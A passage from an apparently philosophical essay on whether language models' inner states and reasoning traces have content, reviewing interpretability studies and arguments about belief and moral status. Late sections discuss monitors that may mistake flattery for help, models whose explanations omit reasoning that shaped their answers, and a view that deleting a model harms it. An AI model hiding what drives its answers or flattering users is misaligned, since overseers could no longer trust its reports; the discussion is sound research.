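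Removing information about one property without disturbing anything else is difficult, because one activation carries information about many properties. An ablation meant to remove information about singular and plural might also scramble the information about which noun goes with which verb. Harding proposes training probes for other properties and checking that their outputs hardly change. Nobody can check every property, so she suggests choosing those that might explain the behaviour, and comparing the ablation with random changes of the same size.

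Her test for error is to correct the activation instead of blurring it. With BERT, researchers would alter the activation until probes classified "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then gave a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation had misrepresented the word. If BERT had no representation of parts of speech at all, there would be nothing to correct.

The test also reveals a weakness in a simpler intervention, which copies an activation from one sentence into another that differs in a single respect. That method depends on the network having represented the first sentence correctly, but researchers often study networks because the networks fail on sentences that seem simple to people.

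*Representation in large language models* (2025) shares much of Harding's account but leaves out the separate condition for error, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps all three conditions and applies them to a circuit that determines whether two faces have the same expression. When such a network gives the wrong label, the paper considers it natural to say that the network misrepresented two inputs as the same, and that this may help explain the mistake. Both papers could be right, since a theory can allow for error without making it a separate condition.

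Harding doesn't present her conditions as a complete theory, and they can't be one, because even a gun's firing pin might satisfy them. If the pin sticks, pushing it forward "corrects" it, and the gun fires as it should. She also leaves researchers to say what task the network is performing, since her tests need some standard for better and worse output.

### An Othello board and a map of the world

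Two experiments from 2023 show the difference between finding information in a network and finding that the network uses it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. They trained a network on lists of moves from 20 million computer-generated games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Training reduced the rate at which it picked an illegal next move from about 93% to about 0.01%.

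Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong. More powerful probes got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about a quarter on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe classified a disc as the opposite colour, and compared the moves that the network predicted with those that were legal on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 without the change. The intervention worked equally well for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. This is hard to explain if the network had only memorised which moves tend to follow which.

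The poor results with linear probes raised the suspicion that the more powerful probes were computing some of the answer themselves. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg largely removed that suspicion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the probes were right about 99% of the time. The network apparently sorted discs into "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. So a probe can fail because researchers chose the wrong categories, even though the network tracks what they are interested in.

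Later work has complicated this result. The narrow rules that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss are compatible with the intervention results, since thousands of them could together keep track of the discs. But they suggest something messier than a player's mental picture of the board. It is also unclear whether the activations are about a board at all, because a program generated the games and there were never any physical discs. The activations may represent positions in an abstract game, or only a pattern in the lists of moves.

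In the other experiment, reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used ordinary language models from the Llama 2 family. They gave the models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the predictions for places around the world had an R² of about 0.91. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the same model, predictions of the years in which historical figures died had an R² of about 0.84.

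These figures are impressive, but they come from probes, so they mainly show that the model contains the information. People often mention neighbouring cities together, so a network that tracked only which names occur together would probably still form a rough map. To test whether the model uses the map, an experiment would have to move Madrid's activation towards Moscow's position on it, without changing anything else about the activation, and then ask the model which capitals are closest to Madrid.

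### Interpretable features in untrained networks

To train a probe, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for patterns without being told which ones matter. It learns a long list of patterns, which researchers call features, and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the activation, each d is a feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is active, with most z's being zero. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and often have a language model describe what those texts have in common, such as "economic development". They count the feature as interpretable if tests show that someone who knew only the description could tell which words activate it.

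*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*) checks whether the sparse autoencoder method gives different results for networks that have learned nothing. If it doesn't, finding an interpretable feature is not enough to show that the network learned to represent something. The experiments used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. One comparison network had the model's random parameters from before training. In others, the trained parameters were replaced with random numbers of similar size, either throughout the network or everywhere except in the layers that turn tokens into vectors and back.

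Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens for each version and sampled 100 features from each layer they studied. A language model with 70 billion parameters described every feature and then tried to tell correctly marked words from incorrectly marked ones. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest Pythia model and matched less closely in the smallest. But when the researchers gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

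This last result helps to explain the others. A network with random parameters scrambles its input, but it scrambles a given word in much the same way each time. If "trainers" always enters as the same vector, the output will usually contain a recognisable pattern that an autoencoder can find. One feature of an untrained network was active for "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. Another was active for "Fest" in the names of festivals. In a fully randomised network, a feature was active for "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It was automatically described as concerning people or entities with authority over something, which shows how easily an explanation can overstate what a feature means.

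These features are the closest thing in current research to accidental representation, but unlike the ant's line, they don't match their objects by coincidence. The network's parameters are random, yet the link between the feature and the word "trainers" holds whenever the word appears, and for a reason. Like the chance network's grapefruit pattern, the feature could therefore represent the word under a theory that requires only information, but not under one that requires selection. Unlike that pattern, it also fails under a theory that requires use, because a random network predicts text very badly and does nothing sensible with the feature.

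Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks that the usual scores had missed, and they don't conclude that trained networks have no meaningful features. Again using entropy, they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active for only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active for eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, while features in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained networks had many features that covered a variety of words and still fitted a single description. The study covered one family of models and one collection of text, so the overlap may differ elsewhere.

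In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did the reverse by keeping a trained language model as it was and making part of the autoencoder random, for instance by setting its features randomly, keeping them fixed, and letting it learn only when to activate them. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether intervening on features could change one fact in the model's output without changing others.

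The result for interventions is the most troubling, because interventions are supposed to show which features a network uses. It suggests that researchers can steer a network with features other than the ones it uses. The rest of the autoencoder had still learned from real activations, so the features may still carry information.

In a separate test, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns, some of which occurred much more often than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried found only 7–9% of the patterns, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth found 43% of the patterns. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong patterns.

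### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Some researchers try to identify a whole procedure inside a network instead of a single feature. They write down an algorithm and propose a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. To test the map, they replace the activations that supposedly stand for one variable with those from another input. If the network's output changes exactly as the algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. This result seems much less likely to occur by accident than a successful probe.

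But the test depends on which maps researchers allow. Most studies use linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that any network can be matched to any algorithm if any map is allowed. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, so no information about the input is lost.

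Suppose the algorithm has a single variable, which records whether a sentence mentions someone twice. If every sentence produces a different activation, an unrestricted map can label each activation "yes" or "no" individually. When researchers change the variable from "yes" to "no", the map can pair that change with an activation that leads the rest of the network to the required answer. The correspondence is then due to the map rather than the network, as with an overly powerful probe. This resembles Newman's objection that a correspondence is trivial if we may choose any relation we like.

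Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated the problem with the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Their maps passed the swapping test 100% of the time on language models with random parameters, even though those models can't do the task.

This shows that passing the test means little without an independent reason for restricting the maps. It doesn't show that all networks work alike, or that a study using linear maps has found nothing. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity once we allow non-linear maps. Harding faces the same issue when she considers limiting her tests to linear probes. One reason to limit them is that layers in a language model typically begin by multiplying activations by weights and adding up the results, so information that a linear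 probe can read is directly available to the next layer. That makes linear maps a sensible first choice, but later layers can also combine activations in non-linear ways.

Shea's requirement that a correspondence be exploitable gives a more general reason to restrict the map, since an unrestricted map may rely on relations that make no difference to the network. Experimenters therefore need to know how the next layer uses the activation, and they can study this.

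*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines interventions with controls. The researchers patched internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning, which means they copied them into another run of the model. They then trained probes to predict which patches would succeed. But states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising where in the reasoning a state came from.

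To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes with the labels "succeeded" and "failed" shuffled among states from the same position. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a successful state above a failed one, where 0.5 is guessing. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. The probes had therefore found a difference between states, beyond their position, that matters when researchers move them. This is good evidence that the states differ in what they can make the model do, but it doesn't show what any of them is about.

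### Which theories of content can the experiments support?

A successful probe is evidence that a state carries information in the loose statistical sense common in machine learning. The correlation it finds rarely meets Dretske's 1981 definition of information, which requires certainty. When a probe recovers a whole map, as in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment, it is also evidence of a structural correspondence, which for Shea can contribute to content but is not enough for it.

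Interventions can show that later parts of a network respond to the information. This helps answer Ramsey's question about what job a state does. It also supports theories like Diacoumis's, which require something to produce a representation and something to use it, without requiring any particular history. Egan could accept the same results as evidence about which function the network computes and still treat words like "board" and "map" as a gloss that researchers add.

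No experiment on a finished network can establish an etiological function, because a chance duplicate of the network would pass every test the original passes. Researchers have to study training itself, which they can do with models like Pythia, whose developers released copies saved at various points during training. If a state appears just as the model starts to predict certain texts better, and removing the state makes those predictions worse, there is some reason to think that training preserved the state because it improved those predictions. Retraining the model with different texts or feedback would be a stronger test, though expensive for a large model.

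To show that a state has a deployment function, researchers need different evidence. They have to intervene on the state to learn how it contributes, and they also need facts about what people use the system for. None of these methods can detect phenomenal intentionality, because a probe or an ablation could give the same result whether or not there was anything it was like to be the network.

Interventions alone also can't show whether the grapefruit pattern is about the fruit or the word, because Harding's test for error, like Williams's experiment, depends on the network's task. Suppose researchers change a pattern that came from misleading texts, and the model now advises the patient to avoid the juice. The original pattern misrepresented the fruit if the model's task is to give true answers, but if its task is to predict what those texts say, the pattern was accurate and the researchers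 introduced an error.

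## What follows if an AI system's words or inner states have content?

Three natural conclusions go beyond the claim that a chatbot's words or inner states have content. If researchers establish that the grapefruit pattern inside a chatbot represents the fruit, people might also conclude that the chatbot believes grapefruit juice is dangerous with simvastatin, that labelling more of its patterns would reveal its other beliefs, and that the reasoning it writes before an answer explains how it reached that answer.

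### From content to belief

A street map shows Waterloo Bridge crossing the Thames, but the map has no beliefs about the bridge. If the publisher puts the bridge in the wrong place, the map is wrong, but it doesn't have a false belief. So having content, even false content, isn't enough for belief.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires, intentions and plans. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them, for example by telling people that Paris is the capital of France. They then rely on links between mental capacities. On their view, anyone who reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anyone who knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. The argument doesn't imply that a map has beliefs, because a map has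 content but doesn't answer questions.

Cappelen and Dever treat these links as evidence, not as definitions. Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a table, shows at most that the evidence could mislead us. Similarly, a man standing over a corpse with a knife might be innocent, but we still have good reason to suspect him. They also mention ants that happen to push pebbles into the shape of the words "We are ants". Such things don't actually happen, so they don't make people any less reliable at recognising minds, and Cappelen and Dever would put that reliability well above 99%.

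But people built up that record when almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. A shopper who has never mistaken anything else for an apple might still be fooled by a wax one, because somebody made it to look like an apple. Similarly, training makes a chatbot produce the kind of text that people write, whether or not this gives it a mind. Cappelen and Dever would ask the sceptic to name something that minds need and chatbots lack. It is fair to ask this of someone who claims that chatbots have no minds, but a person can doubt the evidence without making that claim.

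They also argue that if a chatbot's correct answers didn't come from knowledge, its success would be an unexplained fluke. But an atlas gives the right capitals because geographers checked it, and readers can rely on it without assuming it knows anything. The comparison is less convincing for new problems, such as their example of a race in which exactly two of four runners tie. There are 6 ways to choose the pair and 6 ways to order the pair and the other two runners, so 36 results are possible. A system that can solve unfamiliar puzzles like this does more with its information than an atlas, which makes it a better candidate for having beliefs.

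Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether treating models as having beliefs helps predict their answers. They used 500 cases in each of three areas, including screening patients for kidney disease, and gave the models 16 prompts about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. A model that gives an event a 60% probability should accept a bet that wins £2 if the event happens and loses £1 if it doesn't, because the average gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = £0.80.

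Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to estimate a single number for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. They then used that number to predict the model's other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. They conclude that "belief" is a useful idea for predicting what capable models do, but they don't take a position on whether this is what belief really is.

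The test shows that a model's answers are consistent with one another. An interpretationist could take these results as evidence that the models have beliefs, since we would expect consistency from a believer. But a simple medical calculator could pass the same test by computing one probability for each patient and using it to answer every question.

Belief may also come in degrees. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues against assuming that a machine either has a cognitive ability at a human level or lacks it entirely. If that is right, a chatbot could have some but not all of what belief involves.

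### Can a belief have borrowed content?

Another objection is that a model's states can't be beliefs because they have only derived aboutness. Cappelen and Dever quote the philosopher Emma Borg, who thinks that models produce meaningful text but lack original aboutness. She suggests that if thinking requires original aboutness, it may make no sense to say that models think.

Cappelen and Dever reply that people's beliefs often get their content from elsewhere too. In their example, Alex can think that quarks come in three colours only because she has learned that part of the language. Her thought gets its content from words that already had a meaning, but it is still a belief. They add that even her perceptions get their content from something outside her, since evolution shaped her senses. They argue that getting content from outside doesn't prevent ChatGPT from having beliefs if it doesn't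 prevent Alex from having them.

The quark example is convincing, but the one about perception depends on a broad meaning of "derived". Cappelen and Dever count content as derived if it comes from anything outside the thing that has it, even evolution, which is neither a representation nor a mind. In the usual sense, Alex's perceptions could still have original aboutness. A critic could say that Alex can borrow some of her thoughts only because she has others she didn't borrow, whereas all of a language model's content is borrowed. Whether the critic is right about the model depends on whether training can give its states content of their own.

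Even so, whether a state's aboutness is original or derived doesn't determine whether the state is a belief. Alex's thought about quarks is a belief with borrowed content. The internal clock in thale cress may represent the time of day without borrowing its content from anyone, but few people would say that the plant believes it is noon.

### Consciousness and moral status

Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their book. They doubt that the word refers to a single thing, and they think questions about belief and planning can be answered without discussing consciousness, as they often are in research on animals.

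Finding content in a model wouldn't show that it was conscious. On theories that explain content by information, function or use, a system can have content without having experiences. Some philosophers hold that all original aboutness comes from experience. If they're right, a model with original aboutness would have to be conscious, but we would need to know that it had experiences before we could tell that its aboutness was original. So we couldn't use its aboutness as independent evidence of consciousness.

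The step from content to moral status is just as uncertain. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A map has content, but burning a village's only map may be wrong because the villagers need it, not because the map is wronged. Cappelen and Dever think goals make a difference, because how well a creature's life goes depends partly on whether it achieves its goals. They argue that ChatGPT wants to answer questions, and that we should assume by default that its "life" goes worse if someone deletes it or fills its training data with falsehoods. ChatGPT acquired this goal through training, but they point out that children acquire many of their goals from their parents.

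Papineau's discussion of swamp people gives this view some support. He thought it would be wrong to kill them because they make plans and form relationships. But a system can have goals in a very weak sense. Dennett's chess computer has the goal of winning in that sense, yet few people think losing is bad for it. Cappelen and Dever also report that when they asked Claude, it listed several things it wanted, such as to correct its mistakes. This is weak evidence, because a model trained on what people write about their own wants could produce such a list even if it wanted nothing.

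Cappelen and Dever suggest that a model's wellbeing might count for so little that protecting it would almost never justify even moderate harm to a person. Other philosophers hold that only beings capable of suffering or enjoyment have moral status. On that view, a pain could matter morally even if it wasn't about anything, so content would be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral status.

### A horse, or a cow in the dark?

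Suppose a unit in an image network activates on pictures of horses, so a researcher labels it "horse". The unit then activates on a picture of a cow at night. The network may have mistaken the cow for a horse, or the unit may represent "horse or cow at night", in which case the network has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, and it affects anyone who labels the parts of a network by what activates them.

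More careful study of what activates the unit won't solve the problem. Cappelen and Dever describe a method for finding the image that would activate a unit most strongly. If the image looks like a dog's snout, researchers may call the unit a snout detector. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, which the researchers describe as a snout. Cappelen and Dever imagine discovering that a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lights up whenever someone thinks about Aristotle. This wouldn't show that the person was representing Argentina.

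A defender of teleosemantics would ask what training selected the unit for. If training kept the unit because it responded to horses, its response to the cow looks like an error. But if the training data included no cows at night, training selected neither for nor against that response. Training may not have given the unit a function of its own. A network could recognise horses by combining one unit that responds to horses and submarines with another that responds to horses and tarantula legs, since only horses would activate both. When a submarine activates the first unit, the network hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

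In an online discussion of the horse example, one commenter proposed looking at what the observer predicts next. Someone who sees the animal in the dark and confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse is wrong if it reveals a cow. But someone who thinks a brown coat and a black-and-white one are equally likely hasn't made that mistake, and their inner state may mean "horse or cow at night".

We could apply this test to a network that sharpens dark, blurred pictures. Suppose 30% of the dark animals that activate the unit are cows, all with horns. If the network gives horns a probability of about 0.3 whenever the unit is active in a dark picture, it is treating the activity as a sign of a horse or a cow. If it gives horns a probability of 0.01 and fills in a mane, it is treating the activity as a sign of a horse, and it is wrong about the cow. The test doesn't depend on the network's history,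 so even a chance duplicate could make mistakes.

However, the test assumes we already know what the predictions are about, and a prediction of horns needs content just as much as the unit does. We can avoid this by comparing the network's picture with a clear photograph pixel by pixel, but that finds only an error about pixels. Similarly, a language model that correctly predicts that a text will misname Australia's capital makes no error by this test. And when a prediction is false, a later part of the network may have misused the information from the unit.

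The right label matters most when someone uses it to monitor a system. Suppose a company watches a unit in its chatbot that researchers have labelled "true". If every true statement in their tests was also widely believed, the unit might represent either truth or wide belief. Both would give the same result for most ordinary statements, but a unit that represents wide belief would also mark popular falsehoods as true, and those are among the statements the company most needs to catch. Similarly, a pattern labelled "help the user" might track whether a reply will please the user, and the company would then mistake flattery for help.

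Researchers can label a pattern inside a system correctly and still not know what the system takes to be true. A pattern that represents horses could be active while a chatbot reads "There are no horses in the field" or writes a story about a unicorn. To show that the chatbot believes there is a horse in the field, researchers would need evidence that it relies on there being one when it answers questions and makes decisions. To show that it has a goal, they would need evidence that it chooses actions because those actions help achieve the goal.

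Failing to find a state is also weak evidence that the system isn't reasoning. Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker who puts sentences together using rough shortcuts that she learned by checking them against the rules of grammar. A brain scan while she talks might show only the shortcuts, but Cappelen and Dever think she is still following the rules.

### Does a model's written reasoning explain its answer?

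Many recent language models write a passage of reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A trace can be about a problem without describing how the model solved it, even if it seems to. Similarly, a pupil can copy an answer from a friend and then write plausible working above it.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with traces that a program could check. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace of a search for a path, and a correct path. The traces came from A*, a standard search procedure that always explores next the available cell with the lowest value of

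f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start to cell n, and h(n) is the distance from n to the goal if there were no walls. For a cell at (1, 3) and a goal at (2, 5), h is 1 + 2 = 3. Each line of the trace records a definite step, so the checking program could detect, for example, whether the model had tried to explore a wall.

One model trained on correct traces solved 79.9% of new mazes of the type it had trained on, and 97.7% of those solutions came with a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the traces between examples, so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with the trace from an unrelated maze. A model trained on these examples solved 83.3% of the new mazes, although none of its traces was valid. A model trained without traces solved 10.0%. With a second, more open type of maze, the model trained on correct traces solved 56.2% and the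 one trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%.

Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, raised the correct-trace model's score on the open mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A trace can therefore help a model find the right path even if the trace is invalid. In another experiment, swapping only some of the training traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness.

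They allow that traces could have a meaning that people can interpret, but think any such meaning may be a "fortuitous coincidence" that arises because the training data contained similar explanations. Training selected for a match with those explanations, so the words in such a trace wouldn't have arisen by accident. The coincidence would be that their meaning matched what the network computed.

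These were small models that learned a single task. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model already trained on other text, the advantage of swapped traces mostly disappeared. On four of the five types of maze, the version trained on swapped traces did worse than the one trained without traces. On one of those four, correct traces raised accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3%, while swapped traces lowered it slightly, to 76.6%. Although a model can manage without a meaningful trace, a meaningful trace may still help when there is one.

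Models trained on swapped traces also did badly on harder problems in a study of arithmetic. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial word problems. Models trained on swapped traces solved about 82% of problems in the range they had trained on, including nearly all of those with up to four operations. At fifteen operations they solved about 20%, compared with 98.8% for a model trained on correct traces. On still longer problems, they scored close to the 15% that a model could get by always answering zero. One explanation is that a model can solve a short problem without using what its trace means but needs a meaningful trace to solve a long one.

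Even the model trained only on correct traces often produced invalid ones. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid traces, and more than half of those traces used the wrong quantities but had no mistakes in form or arithmetic. Puduppully and colleagues stress that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a billion-parameter model to imitate worked solutions to school mathematics problems. As they corrupted more of the solutions, its accuracy fell from 43.61% to 13.80%. Two of the three kinds of corrupted solution also had wrong final answers, so the decline wasn't due to bad reasoning alone. Reinforcement learning brought accuracy back to about 60%. When the model first imitated just eight three-line examples with incorrect sums, it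 reached 69.30% after reinforcement learning, compared with 35.00% when it skipped the imitation stage. The examples seem to have taught the model how to lay out an answer, which helped it learn to solve the problems.

There is some evidence that traces do affect the answers of larger models. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting text into the traces of large reasoning models changed their answers. When the researchers asked the models to explain the changed answers, the explanations left out the inserted reasoning in over 90% of the cases with extreme hints.

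But a trace can influence a model's answer even if the model doesn't use the reasoning in it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that models tend to follow an answer stated in the trace even when it conflicts with their own correct computation. If an experimenter changes "so the answer is 36" at the end of a trace to "so the answer is 42", the model may copy the new number. To test whether the earlier steps matter, researchers have to change those steps while controlling for any answer the trace states.

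Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to calling these passages "thinking", partly because the name gives users false confidence in the answers. They criticize what users read into the passages, but don't object to research on how the passages help the model. They also treat instructions to other software differently. If a model issues a command that deletes a file, the file is deleted regardless of what the preceding text meant.

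The same distinction matters when investigators study groups of AI agents, which are models that can act on their own. Puduppully and colleagues mention an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found a trace in which an agent considered sacrificing its own success for the good of the group. Computer logs can show which messages such an agent sent and what it did, but its reasons are harder to establish. If removing only the passage about sacrifice from the trace led the agent to do something else, that would be better evidence that the passage affected its choice.
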